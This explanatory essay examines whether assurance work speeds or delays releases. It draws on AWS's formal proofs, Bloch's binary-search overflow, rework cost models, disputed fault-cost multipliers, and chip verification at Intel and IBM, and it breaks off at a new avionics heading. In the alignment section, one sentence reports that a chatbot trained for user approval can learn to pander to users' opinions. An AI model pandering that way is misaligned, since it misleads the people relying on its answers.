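# When assurance techniques speed up deployment instead of slowing it

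## What assurance is and how it can delay or hasten a release

Assurance is the work of finding out whether a product behaves as it should, and the evidence that work produces. Chip makers do it before they send a design to the factory, aircraft manufacturers before an airliner carries passengers, and AI developers before they offer a new model to the public. It takes time. If a team finishes building a product in March and then checks it until May, customers go without it for two months, while a competitor who skipped the checks may have been selling since March. Managers can therefore come to see assurance as a delay they accept for safety or because a regulator requires it.

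Some companies report that assurance sped up their releases. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing and storage over the internet, and its storage service, S3, uses an index to find each customer's data among some 400 trillion stored objects. In AWS's *An unexpected discovery*, Byron Cook, who founded Amazon's automated reasoning group, writes that engineers used to improve this index only about once a quarter, because each change required extreme care and long testing. Then they wrote a mathematical description of how the system should behave, used it to find a bug that had puzzled them for some time, and proved that no other bugs of the same type remained. After that, they had the confidence to release updates every one to two months.

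AI developers make similar claims. In *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, engineers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, argue that rigorous testing speeds up development, though they concede that it may look like "overhead that slows down shipping". When a more powerful model comes out, they write, teams that already have automated tests can move their product to it in days, while teams without them face weeks of testing.

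Both companies are describing their own work and have something to sell. AWS advertises its proofs to customers who worry about security, and Anthropic sells the models those teams would adopt. Cook gives no figure for the labor that went into the mathematical description, and Anthropic gives no measurements to support its "days" and "weeks". Judging such claims requires knowing what kind of checking a team did and what it means by "sooner".

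### Claims, specifications and verification

The joint standard *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2025) defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. The claim must be a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car stops within 40 meters from 100 kilometers an hour on a dry road." "The brakes are good" is too vague to qualify. Test results, inspections, simulations and audits can all serve as evidence. A team that feels sure of its product without such evidence has no assurance in this sense, even if the product turns out to be sound.

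A specification is a statement of what a system must and must not do, precise enough to check against. Verification means checking that the system meets its specification, while validation means checking that the specification describes what people need. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) phrase verification as the question "did I build the system right?" and validation as "did I build the right system?"

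According to the ISO/IEC/IEEE standard, reducing uncertainty can be worth the effort even when the team's best estimate does not change, because the team then has a better basis for a decision. This helps explain how checking could save time. Cook says the S3 engineers held back because they could not be confident that a change was safe. A check that only confirmed what they already believed would still have let them act earlier.

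### Testing some inputs and proving a property for all of them

Binary search is a very small program that illustrates what different kinds of checking can establish. It finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle, deciding which half the entry must be in, and repeating with that half. The program keeps two numbers, `low` and `high`, marking the part of the list still to be searched, and computes the middle position as `(low + high) / 2`, dropping any fraction. With `low` at 0 and `high` at 9, the result is 4. A reasonable specification for this line is that the result must never fall below `low` or above `high`.

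Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the specification. A tester might try lists of ten, a thousand and a million entries, and the line would pass each time even though it is wrong. In *Extra, Extra*, Bloch (2006) recounts that he wrote this line for the standard library of the programming language Java, and that it was there for about nine years before it broke someone's program. Java stores such a number in 32 bits, so the largest value that fits is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. If `low` and `high` are both 1.5 billion, their sum of 3 billion does not fit and wraps around to −1,294,967,296. Half of that is −647,483,648, and because no list has an entry at a negative position, the program stops with an error. The fault appears only in lists of roughly a billion entries or more, which few people had when programmers first wrote the line.

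More testing would have helped only if someone had thought to try enormous lists. Nobody could have tried every valid pair of `low` and `high`, because there are about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ of them, and a computer checking a billion every second would need some 73 years.

A proof deals with all the pairs at once. One of the repairs that Bloch suggests is to compute the middle as `low + (high - low) / 2`. The argument that this version meets the specification takes three steps:

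1. `low` is at least 0 and at most `high`, so `high - low` lies between 0 and `high`, and it fits in 32 bits.
2. Halving that difference and dropping any fraction gives a number between 0 and `high - low`.
3. Adding `low` gives a number between `low` and `high`, which fits in 32 bits because `high` does.

These steps don't depend on the values of `low` and `high`. Galois' *formal methods*, an explainer from a company that sells this kind of work, makes a comparison with the Pythagorean theorem, which mathematicians proved without measuring every right triangle. Formal verification applies the same idea to engineering. It is a mathematical proof, usually by computer, that a design or program meets its specification for every input the proof covers.

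In Amazon Science's *How to integrate formal proofs into software development*, a proof's guarantee covers any input that meets stated assumptions, including assumptions about the environment in which the code runs. Bloch's bug illustrates why these assumptions matter. He had learned binary search from Jon Bentley, whose own textbook version contained the same fault even though Bentley had proved it correct and tested it. Bentley assumed that the line gave the average of the two numbers, as it would in ordinary mathematics, but the line can give the wrong result when whole numbers have to fit in 32 bits. Cook, at AWS, gives further examples of what a proof may assume, such as a bug-free processor and a bug-free compiler (the program that translates code into machine instructions).

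A proof can also succeed against a poor specification. Suppose a programmer replaced the whole calculation with `low`. The result would never fall below `low` or above `high`, so the proof would succeed. But the search would then move through the list one entry at a time, and might examine all 1.5 billion entries in a list where a proper binary search would examine at most 31. Validation can catch this kind of mistake, but verification cannot, because the program meets its specification.

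Bloch concluded that programmers should test their programs as well as prove them correct, and in practice engineers use many methods. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai describe a range from fuzzing, in which a computer generates many random inputs, to full mathematical proof. They consider proof worth the considerable effort for critical security boundaries, such as the code that decides who may do what. They also say a steep learning curve is one of the main barriers to wider use. According to Amazon Science, large commercial software projects rarely use formal verification, so AWS is unusual in using it so much.

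### Alignment, evaluations and safeguards

A chatbot is an AI system built around a model, a program that learned its abilities from large amounts of data. The developer adds other parts, such as the chat window and filters on the model's inputs and outputs. No programmer wrote a line of code that determines how the chatbot answers a question about medicine, so an engineer who wants to verify the answer has no equivalent of `(low + high) / 2` to examine.

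Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, within acceptable limits. As with the poor specification above, training can achieve what developers literally asked for but not what they wanted. Casper and colleagues note that a chatbot trained to say things users approve of can learn to pander to each user's opinions. They add that scientists still largely do not know what goals, if any, today's models have, so alignment research in practice concentrates on behavior. Alignment may also require extra money, cause delays or reduce performance, which researchers call the alignment tax.

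An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. In the simplest form, as Anthropic describes it, the evaluator gives the model an input and applies a grading rule to the output. The rule may be mechanical, such as checking whether the model's code runs correctly, or it may require judgment by a person or another model. A model can respond differently to the same task each time, so evaluators run each task several times.

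A safeguard is a measure around a model that reduces harmful use or behavior, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with building a weapon. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any measure intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm. The narrower sense distinguishes safeguards from alignment. An aligned model would decline to help with the weapon, whereas the filter stops the request before the model can respond, and a developer may well want both.

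Evaluations are a form of testing, since they sample only some of an enormous number of possible inputs. According to Casper and colleagues, current methods do not allow strong mathematical assurances about how the most capable AI systems will behave, although researchers are working on proofs about narrower objects, such as code that an AI has written or the software that contains the AI. This is a reason for caution in applying the AWS example to AI. Cook credits the faster updates partly to a proof that a whole type of bug was absent, and AI developers have no comparable proof about a chatbot's behavior.

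### Rework and release gates

Rework is the work of diagnosing, repairing and remaking something when someone finds a fault after a major commitment. A programmer can correct Bloch's line in a minute while the code is still on the screen. Once other people's programs depend on the library, somebody has to trace a failure back to that line, publish a new version and get those people to install it. Anthropic's engineers describe similar rework on an AI product without evaluations, where the team waits for complaints, reproduces the failure by hand, fixes it, and hopes that nothing else has become worse.

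A release gate is a condition that a product must meet before its developer may release it. The developer, a customer or a government can set the condition. Under the ISO/IEC/IEEE standard, the buyer often gives approval when a supplier builds something for one customer, and a government body may give it where regulation applies. AI systems have gates too. Casper and colleagues write that the risk assessments which laws and company commitments now require can determine whether a system that cost billions of dollars is used at all. Developers or regulators can use a safety case to make such a decision. Bengio and colleagues define a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting.

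If no formal rule requires evidence before release, a week of checking delays a product that could have been released that week. When there is such a rule, a team that gathers the evidence faster can release earlier. Customers' doubts can have a similar effect even without a formal rule. Casper and colleagues report that uncertainty about the reliability and security of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, has become a barrier to their adoption.

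### Three meanings of "faster"

Companies that say checking made them faster may be measuring any of three intervals. Time to first release runs from the start of a project to when customers can first use the product. Time to a release that stays in use runs from the same start to the first version that the developer does not have to withdraw or replace because of a fault. Time between later changes runs from one update of an existing product to the next.

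Time to first release, time to a lasting release and the frequency of later improvements can rank the same teams differently. Suppose two teams start work on the same day. The first releases its product in week 20, discovers a serious fault, withdraws the product in week 22 and releases a corrected version in week 30. The second spends four more weeks on checking and releases in week 24, and its product stays in use. The first team reached its first release four weeks earlier, but the second reached a lasting release six weeks earlier. We can't tell from either date how often each team will be able to improve its product afterwards.

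Cook's figures for S3 cover the time between later changes to a service that AWS had already built up over 15 years. They don't show whether the same mathematics would have hastened or delayed the original launch. Anthropic's comparison of days with weeks also concerns a change, the replacement of one model by another in an existing product. Both accounts are therefore compatible with the belief that checking postpones a first release.

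Checking shortens any of these intervals only when it saves more time than it takes, and there are four routes by which it can do so:

- **Fewer repeats.** The team finds a fault before a costly commitment and avoids the rework, so the release that stays in use comes earlier.
- **Cheaper evidence.** A team that has to demonstrate something in any case finds a quicker way to demonstrate it, for example by replacing laborious manual tests with a proof.
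- **More frequent change.** Engineers who can quickly establish that a change is safe no longer need to save up their changes for a few heavily tested updates a year.
- **Permission to release.** The evidence satisfies a developer, customer or government that would otherwise have kept the product off the market or out of use.

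## When time spent checking is recovered later

With a simple formula, a team can estimate when a check will save more time than it takes.

### A model of checking and rework

Let B be the time a team needs to build a product, and V the checking time that delays its release. After checking, the team makes a commitment that is slow to undo, such as ordering a production run. The committed version fails with probability q(V), which gets smaller as V grows. R is the time it takes to repair a failed version and make it again. If the team can fail at most once, the expected time to a release that stays in use is

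B + V + q(V)R

"Expected" here means the average over many such projects. Suppose R is 20 weeks and one more week of checking would lower q by 0.08. That week saves 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 weeks of rework on average, so it is worthwhile. If a further week would lower q by only 0.03, it would save 0.6 weeks, which is less than the week it takes, so the team should stop before that week. In general, more checking helps while −q′(V)R exceeds 1, where q′(V) is the rate at which q changes as V increases.

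A repaired version can fail too. Suppose each attempt fails independently with the same probability q, and let F be the expected number of failures before a success. With probability q the first attempt fails, which adds one failure and puts the team back where it started. So F = q(1 + F), which gives F = q/(1 − q), and the expected time becomes

B + V + Rq/(1 − q)

Any checking that the team repeats after a repair counts as part of R.

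Suppose an extra month of checking cuts q from 0.6 to 0.4. If R is four months, expected rework falls from 4 × 0.6/0.4 = 6 months to 4 × 0.4/0.6 = 2.67 months. The checking saves 3.33 months of rework, for a net gain of 2.33 months. If R is one day, expected rework falls from 1.5 days to 0.67 days, so the month of checking saves less than a day. The extra checking breaks even when R is 1.2 months. Real products fall on both sides of that point. A chip that needs another fabrication run can take months to remake, while the operators of an online service can sometimes go back to the previous version in minutes.

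The result in the four-month case assumes that the team can fail more than once. If it could fail only once, the extra month of checking would cut expected rework by just 0.8 months, from 2.4 to 1.6, so the lasting release would come slightly later. The true figure probably lies between the results of the two formulas. Engineers learn from a failure, which should make the next attempt safer, but repairs also introduce new faults.

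Even when checking saves a lot of time on average, many teams will lose time by doing it. In the example, 40% of products would have worked at the first attempt without the extra month of checking, so for them the month is wasted. Managers notice the extra month but not the failures it prevents, which may be one reason checking has a reputation for slowing things down.

### Parallel checks, replacements and repair queues

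V includes only the checking that holds up the release. If a team runs four weeks of tests and three of those weeks overlap with programming, V is one week. Software teams often overlap the two through continuous integration, in which a server builds and tests the program whenever a programmer submits a change. *The Effects of Continuous Integration on Software Development* (2021), a review of earlier research, includes an argument that this also makes repairs quicker, because a programmer who learns of a fault immediately can more easily tell which change caused it. The results are mixed. One study in the review found that open-source projects resolved issues at a higher rate after adopting continuous integration, and another found that resolution tended to slow.

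A new check may let a team drop an old one. If two weeks of automated checking replace six weeks of manual testing, the release comes four weeks sooner even if q does not change. But the manual tests may catch problems that the new check misses. If R is four months, a rise in q from 0.4 to 0.5 would add 1.33 months of expected rework, more than the four weeks saved.

Finding faults faster helps little if engineers can't repair them as quickly. Suppose a tool finds 30 serious faults a week for two weeks, and the engineers can repair ten a week. After two weeks they have repaired 20 of the 60 faults and need four more weeks for the rest, so the release waits six weeks. A tool that found all 60 on the first day wouldn't change the release date, since q falls only when somebody repairs a fault. The team would do better to start with the faults that would force a recall and leave minor ones for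 a later update.

### Where the hundredfold figure comes from

So far R has been a fixed number. Many software engineers believe it grows steeply the longer a fault goes unnoticed, and often say a late repair costs 10 to 100 times more than an early one. If that were generally true, early checking would nearly always be worthwhile.

*Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) begins with the claim that finding and fixing a problem after delivery is "often 100 times more expensive" than doing so while the team is still settling requirements (what the program must do) and design. The paper puts the ratio nearer to 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems, and notes that good design can lower it in large systems by confining most repairs to small parts of the program. *An Ounce of Prevention* (McConnell, 2001) reports a range of 50 to 200 times, from a 1988 paper that Boehm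 co-wrote.

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues traced the citations back and found that nearly all of them led to Boehm, who first reported the effect in 1976. His 1981 textbook, *Software Engineering Economics*, plotted figures from large systems at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies, and showed a much flatter line for small projects. The underlying data points were never public, and in two of the four original sources it is unclear whether "cost" meant hours of work or money.

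Another popular set of ratios has even weaker support. A textbook by Roger Pressman gives the cost of correcting an error as 1 unit during design, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. Later writers often attribute these numbers to a study by the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". Bossavit, in *Rubric*, found that Pressman cited course notes from 1981 and that the institute was an internal training program for IBM staff. Nobody has produced the project data, which may never have existed.

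Some of the high figures can be traced to a source. In *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*, Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues (2004) estimated for NASA that a mistake in the requirements costs 21 to 78 times as much to fix during integration and testing, and from 29 to more than 1,500 times as much once the system is operating. Their estimates were for systems like large spacecraft and military aircraft, where a fix may involve hardware, and one of their three methods used a hypothetical project. They also cited nine sets of earlier figures in support. Menzies and colleagues checked these and found that only Boehm's book rested on real project data and that four of the others were fictitious examples.

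In a series of online expert workshops, participants from Toshiba and IBM reported ratios of 137 to 1 and 117 to 1 for large projects, again without publishing the data. *Building an Experience Base for Software Engineering* (Basili, Tesoriero and colleagues, 2001) describes the first workshop as a two-hour typed discussion in which about 12% of the responses dealt with actual data and citations. Page, of the contractor CSC, reported a smaller increase at NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, where the average effort to correct an error often roughly doubled from one phase to the next. That would mean a fourfold rise between programming and acceptance testing.

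The claim that problems cost far more to fix the later they are found is still in circulation. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Never Work in Theory, 2021) reports that all four undergraduate textbooks its author still owned taught it. *Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines Is More Cost-Effective Than Late-Stage Validation* (2026) repeats multipliers of up to 100 to argue for earlier checks on the data that people label for AI systems, but acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the principle applies to that work.

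### What project records show

Menzies and colleagues tested whether faults take longer to resolve the later they are removed, using data from 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The projects included banking systems, medical devices and online shops, and half of them lasted between 33 and 118 days. Developers logged their working time in minutes and recorded the phases in which they introduced and removed each fault. The researchers divided the time spent on each checking or repair task by the number of faults it dealt with. They then grouped the faults by the phase in which they were introduced and compared how long they took to resolve in each later phase.

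The median repair time for coding mistakes was 10 minutes in code review, 13 in system testing and 16 in acceptance testing, where users try the product. For requirements mistakes, it was 13 minutes in requirements review, 10 when programmers tested individual units, 33 when they tested the units together and 24 in system testing. The only difference that was both statistically significant and more than small was for planning mistakes, which took 24 minutes to fix in unit testing and 8 in requirements review. The slowest tenth of repairs did not become a hundred times slower either. For requirements mistakes, the 90th percentile rose from 42 minutes in review to 126 in system testing.

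This is good evidence against a universal law, but it leaves many questions unanswered. The records stop at delivery, where the largest multipliers are supposed to apply. They measure hours of work, whereas a release date depends on elapsed time. Every project also used the Team Software Process, a management method that strongly emphasizes early review and was developed at the institute where two of the researchers worked. The newsletter Computer Things objects that this method is unusually heavyweight. Menzies and colleagues accept that such methods may have suppressed the effect, and that it may still occur in very large or safety-critical systems.

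Medians are also a poor guide to R. The formula needs an average, and a few terrible repairs can raise an average a long way while leaving the median untouched. Nichols (2020), in *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development*, supplies averages for 35 projects at three companies that used the same method:

| Average hours per fix | Code review | Unit test | Integration test | System test | After release |
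|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avionics | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 3.94 | 0.04 |
| Business intelligence | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 4.35 |
| Design automation | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

At the avionics company, a fix in system testing took 44 times as long as one in code review. The company's figure of 0.04 hours for a fix after release is hard to believe and probably rests on very few records. At the business software company, repair times hardly rose until release, then jumped to 48 times the code-review figure. At the design-automation company, the increase was only fourfold. Nichols calls the differences in repair time small, which fairly describes the design-automation company but is hard to reconcile with the largest figures for the other two.

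These ratios probably exaggerate what a team would save by looking earlier. They compare different faults, and those that get through several rounds of review may be harder to fix whenever someone finds them. Shape of Code's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (2021) reports a much smaller increase in repair time across about 7,000 faults from one safety-critical project. Repair time rose roughly with the square root of the number of phases between making a mistake and detecting it, so a fault found four phases later took about twice as long to fix as one found in the next phase. The post also notes that early detection itself takes effort, and that some mistakes can be found only when the parts of a program run together.

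If there are many faults, even a moderate difference can make up for the time a quick check takes. Nichols studied static analysis tools, which examine a program without running it. He estimated that they lowered both total development effort and the number of faults left at the end, although the change in effort was very small at the business software company. In *The CESAW dataset* (Jones and Nichols, 2021), Nichols concludes that such tools don't slow initial development, because programmers find and fix the faults so much faster than they could in testing. In the formula, the early check shortens B, which includes the repairs that testing makes necessary, so the first release need not come later. The estimate of what would have happened without the tools comes from a model and excludes license fees and training.

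For a slow check, the multiplier matters less than how much calendar time R takes. If a five-minute repair takes a hundred times longer, it still takes only a little over eight hours, which would not justify a month's delay. Late repairs can be small jobs. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) collected 212 software faults that had survived review and release. The median time between the change that introduced a fault and the change that repaired it was 88 days, and a language model rated 125 of the repairs as less than 15 minutes' work.

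Getting a repair to customers can take much longer than writing it. A discussion under the Shape of Code post notes that if a device has no suitable connection to the outside world, customers may have to send it back or the maker may have to visit them. An internet connection removes most of that delay, but it also tempts manufacturers to ship before they have finished testing. Shipping early may even be the right decision for the manufacturer's own schedule, since a shorter R makes each week of checking worth less. The formula leaves out harm to people who use the device before the repair arrives.

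## Semiconductors: avoiding a second fabrication run

A manufacturer can update a device's software over the internet, but it has to make a chip again to correct the circuitry. That usually takes months, so chip makers have a strong reason to find faults before fabrication.

### From design to first silicon

Engineers write most of a digital chip's design as code that describes what the circuits should do at each tick of the chip's clock. They test this code by simulating it on ordinary computers, then turn it into a layout of transistors and wires. They send the design to the factory in a step called tape-out. The factory makes a set of masks, which are plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip, and uses them to print the layers onto a disc of silicon. Engineers call the first chips that come back "first silicon".

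If those chips have a serious fault, the company may need a respin, a further fabrication run to correct it. The engineers have to find the cause, change the design and check it again. Then the factory has to replace some or all of the masks and process new silicon. According to *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues at Intel, 2009), a team of more than 500 typically needs another 9 to 12 months after tape-out to get a new processor design ready for production. Faults are much harder to trace in that period because engineers can no longer see and control everything that happens inside the circuit.

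Simulation is too slow for chip designers to be sure of a design before they fabricate it. A simulation of the whole Core i7 ran at two or three clock cycles a second, while the finished processor ran at 2.66 billion. One computer would have needed between 28 and 42 years to simulate one second of the chip's operation. According to Kaivola and colleagues, all the simulation that a large server farm does before tape-out adds up to no more than a few minutes on one real processor. Intel therefore did not expect the first version to be free of faults, and aimed to tape out a chip that worked well enough for engineers to keep testing it.

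Foundries, which manufacture chips to other firms' designs, generally keep the price of masks for their newest processes confidential. For a successful product, lost time may matter more than the cost of new masks. In August 2024 Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, disclosed that it had changed the mask of its new Blackwell processor to improve yield, the share of chips that come out usable. CRN's *Nvidia* mentions press reports of a delay of three months or more. Nvidia's chief financial officer, quoted in The Next Platform's *Nvidia Says "Blackwell" GPU Issues Are Fixed, Ramp Starts In Fiscal Q4*, expected several billion dollars of Blackwell revenue in the fourth fiscal quarter. A one-quarter delay would postpone sales on that scale, although Nvidia could keep selling its previous generation of chips in the meantime.

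Better checking of the chip's logic would probably not have prevented the Blackwell change. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts that "there were no functional changes necessary", Quartz reported. The circuits worked as designed, but the factory couldn't produce enough good copies.

### Faults found after the chips were sold

The best-known logic fault in a processor affected division on Intel's Pentium, released in 1993. The chip used a method similar to long division, in which each step estimates the next digit of the answer, and it took the estimates from a table with 2,048 entries. Later steps could correct a slightly wrong estimate, but five entries that should have contained 2 contained 0, an error too large for the method to correct. *Intel's $475 million error*, an analysis of the chip's circuitry under a microscope, puts the frequency of wrong answers at about one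 in 9 billion random divisions. Even the wrong answers were usually correct to eight or nine digits.

Intel's testers found the fault in May 1994. The company thought it trivial and quietly corrected the design. In October a mathematics professor, Thomas Nicely, noticed wrong results in his research on prime numbers and wrote to computer magazines and colleagues. Intel then offered a replacement only to customers who could convince one of its engineers that they needed the accuracy. The story reached television news and talk shows, and on December 12 IBM announced it was halting shipments of Pentium computers. A week later Intel agreed to replace the chip for anyone who asked, at a cost of $475 million.

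Intel spent this sum on replacing chips that customers already owned, not on a respin, though people often cite it as the price of inadequate checking. It had already corrected the circuit and was selling good chips when the dispute began, but its first response made many customers angry. Intel estimated that a typical user would encounter the fault once in 27,000 years, while IBM, which had a competing processor, estimated once every few days. The microscope analysis mostly supports Intel's view and finds only one person, Nicely, who appears to have noticed the fault in real use. Robert Colwell, the architect of Intel's next processor, thought the affair might have benefited the company by making the Pentium famous.

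The cause is also disputed, and which check would have caught the fault depends on it. Intel blamed a script that left out five entries when it transferred the table to the chip's design. The microscope analysis found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, in a pattern that fits a mathematical mistake about where one region of the table should end. If Intel was right, comparing the circuit with the intended table would have exposed the fault. If the intended table was wrong, that comparison would have found no mismatch, and engineers would have needed to check the circuit against the definition of division.

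Intel's next processor, the Pentium Pro of 1995, could load small corrections to its microcode each time the computer started. Microcode is the set of built-in instructions that control the chip's internal steps. Intel had added this feature to help its engineers with debugging, then realized it could also repair chips that customers were already using. Since then, some hardware faults have become almost as quick to fix as software bugs.

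In 2011, Intel recalled a new support chip, code-named Cougar Point, because of a fault that no such correction could remove. Intel disclosed in a press release that some of the chip's connections for disk drives could degrade over time. Computers containing the chip had been on sale only since January 9, and Intel stopped shipments at the end of that month. It had already corrected the design, and expected to deliver new chips in late February and return to full volume in April. Intel estimated that repairs and replacements would cost $700 million. It also expected to lose $300 million of revenue in the first quarter, but did not expect a material effect on revenue for the year.

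The estimate shows how expensive a fault can become within weeks of launch, even when a fix is ready. It is weaker evidence for any particular method of checking. A proof about the chip's logic would assume that its transistors never wear out, so it would not cover a circuit that degrades with use. Intel credited its ongoing quality assurance with finding the problem, but the discovery came too late to avoid the recall.

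### Proof instead of testing at Intel

According to Kaivola and colleagues, Intel first made a concerted effort to verify arithmetic circuits by proof on the Pentium Pro. For years, its engineers used proofs in addition to a full program of tests. On the Core i7, they used proof as the main method for the execution cluster, a large component that performs the processor's calculations. The cluster carries out more than 2,700 microinstructions, the small internal steps into which the processor divides a program's instructions.

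The usual method was coverage-driven testing. Testers list every interesting situation they can think of, then feed random inputs to a simulated circuit until they have triggered nearly all of them. They hope these inputs will also trigger situations they didn't think of. Kaivola and colleagues call this very powerful in practice, but a single operation on two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, or roughly a 1 followed by 48 zeros.

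Symbolic simulation can cover all of these inputs at once. Ordinary simulation puts a 0 or a 1 on each input wire and calculates the output, whereas symbolic simulation puts a variable on each wire and produces a formula. Suppose a circuit should output 1 when exactly one of its inputs, *a* and *b*, is 1, but the designer used a component that computes "*a* or *b*". A tester who tries only 0 and 0, 0 and 1, and 1 and 0 will see three correct answers. Symbolic simulation produces the formula "*a* or *b*", while the specification is "*a* or *b*, but not both". The computer compares the two formulas and reports that they differ when both inputs are 1.

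Intel's engineers wrote a specification for each microinstruction and had a computer check that the circuit always produced the specified result. The formulas in these checks can become too large for a computer to handle, so the engineers had several ways to shrink them. For multiplication and division, they split the calculation into stages and proved each stage separately. They could also replace the value on a wire with "unknown". If the proof still succeeded, the result was correct whatever the wire's value.

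Each proof relied on assumptions. Some were about the cluster's own internal state, and the engineers proved these by showing that a statement with about 800 parts was true when the cluster started up and that, if it was true at one moment, it would still be true at the next. Other assumptions were about the rest of the processor. The engineers turned these into automatic checks that ran during simulations of the whole chip, and found that many needed refining.

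Intel began with separate teams for proof and testing, but wound down the testing team's work on the cluster during development. Engineers kept the simple early tests and some harder ones, used testing temporarily where proofs were late, and dropped coverage-driven testing. Five to eight people worked on the proofs at a time, for a total of about 20 person-years. Kaivola and colleagues consider this effort comparable to that of a normal testing team, "perhaps slightly on the high side". The team reran a selection of proofs every night and all of them every week. These reruns used a fraction of the computing power that the usual tests need.

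Removing the old tests was essential to keeping the cost competitive. When engineers add proofs to a complete set of tests, the tests find most of the faults first, and the proofs look like a poor investment. Proving only part of a component also saves little testing. Testers still have to exercise that part, because they rely on broad coverage to reach situations nobody has listed.

### The faults that the proofs missed

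Three faults in the execution cluster reached silicon, and Intel had to correct them before the chip was ready for production:

- The chip signaled an event incorrectly when one unit passed a value representing negative infinity directly to an operation that stored it. The specification was incomplete. It treated the condition for signaling the event as something that didn't matter, so the proof accepted any behavior.
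- The processor can run two threads, or streams of instructions, at once. If both threads simultaneously announced whether they were in 64-bit mode, the chip recorded one thread's answer for both. The engineers had not finished verifying this part of the circuit before tape-out.
- When a program used certain invalid memory addresses, the chip reported the wrong type of error. The cluster correctly followed its agreed procedure for communicating with the memory circuits, but the procedure itself was wrong.

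Before tape-out, simulation of the whole chip caught two more faults that the proofs had missed. In one, the circuit and its specification both reused material from an earlier project and lacked the same intended change. The other was in an area where the proofs were unfinished. Of the five misses, three came from faulty specifications and two from late work. Kaivola and colleagues stress that none came from a flaw in the method. That is fair, but engineers still made errors in specifications for arithmetic, which are about as clear as specifications get.

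Fewer faults reached silicon from this cluster than from any other. The choice of component may partly explain this, since Intel had been verifying arithmetic for over a decade and the team could reuse code and strategies from earlier projects. Kaivola and colleagues say their direct method works less well on control circuits, where many operations depend on one another, so the same effort elsewhere on the chip might have produced a worse result.

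The project also does not show that proof saved Intel a second fabrication run. Since the other clusters let more faults through, the processor would almost certainly have needed correcting even if the execution cluster had been perfect. A company avoids another run only if it removes every fault that would force one. If a chip has ten parts, each with an independent 10% chance of containing such a fault, the chance of needing another run is about 65%. Making one part perfect lowers it only to about 61%.

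Kaivola and colleagues, all of whom worked at Intel, describe proof as competitive with testing in cost and timeliness. They write that the work was considerably easier on later projects and was already producing useful results early on, which they hoped would lead to a clean design sooner. They do not report that the Core i7 reached the market earlier, and they give no schedule for a comparable project that relied on testing.

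IBM had a similar experience with its POWER7 processor. Paruthi (2010), in *Large-scale Application of Formal Verification*, reports that proof tools found hundreds of faults, many of which would have been extremely difficult to find any other way. The tools also saved time in two ways that don't depend on avoiding a respin. When designers altered a circuit, for example to save power, the tools could prove that the new version behaved like the old one, so the designers didn't have to repeat lengthy tests. And when a finished chip failed in the laboratory, engineers used the tools to reproduce the failure in a small part of the design, find its cause and confirm the repair. In the earlier formula, this shortens R as well as reducing the chance of failure. Paruthi, who worked at IBM, does not state how many weeks either use saved.

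### Why most chips still need a respin

Chip makers have had decades to improve these methods, yet few now get a chip right the first time. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), conducted with Wilson Research Group, surveyed 320 people working on conventional chips and 284 working on FPGAs, whose circuits customers can reconfigure after manufacture. Verification took about half of project time, and most projects were behind schedule. Only 5% of the respondents working on conventional chips (about 16 people) reported that chips from the first fabrication run were good enough for production, compared with 14.4% in 2024, according to Siemens EDA. The overwhelming majority reported several runs.

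Siemens EDA sells verification software, and a rising failure rate helps its case that customers need more of it. According to the *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024), the company took the precautions of commissioning Wilson Research Group to run the survey and leaving its sales team's customer list out of the sample. But Siemens employees wrote the questions and analyzed the answers.

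Siemens EDA described the 2024 result as the lowest in two decades, but *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) explains that recruitment changed that year, which makes the long-term trend less certain. From 2007 to 2022, participants came from industry lists, including the membership of Siemens' own training site. From 2024, they came from a company that supplies survey participants, and they had to show relevant experience. Siemens EDA warns against treating results from before and after the change as equivalent. However, its 2024 report describes a sample drawn from several industry lists, which is hard to reconcile with the later account.

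The 2024 and 2026 surveys are easier to compare because Siemens EDA says it recruited participants in the same general way for both, but some questions in 2024 had an unusually high number of missing answers. The 2026 participants also included many who design central processors, graphics processors and AI chips. These are some of the hardest chips to get right, so a larger share of them could lower the success rate even if no type of project had become less successful.

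Siemens EDA favors growing complexity as an explanation, but acknowledges that the survey can't establish a cause. *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes chips in which every block is correct and every planned test and proof succeeds, but the product still fails when hardware and software interact under real conditions. Intel's third fault was a small example, in which a cluster correctly followed a procedure that was itself wrong. Respondents now also report that firmware, security and power problems, as well as logic errors, contributed to respins.

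The 5% figure is consistent with checking saving time. SemiWiki reports that respondents to the 2022 survey described a 144% increase in verification engineers since 2014, compared with 50% for design engineers. If companies assign more checking to harder chips, heavy checking and frequent respins will appear together even when the checking helps. To measure its effect, researchers would need to compare similar projects that did different amounts of verification, which the survey wasn't designed to do.

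Some companies may also choose to tape out before they have found every fault. A real chip runs tests about a billion times faster than a simulation of the whole processor, and programmers can start work on it while engineers look for the remaining problems. A manager who expects a second run has little reason to delay the first to fix a fault that the second could correct. For such a team, more checking before tape-out is worthwhile if it avoids a third or fourth run, or catches a fault that would keep the first chips from working well enough to test.

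## Avionics software: replacing slow tests with cheaper proof

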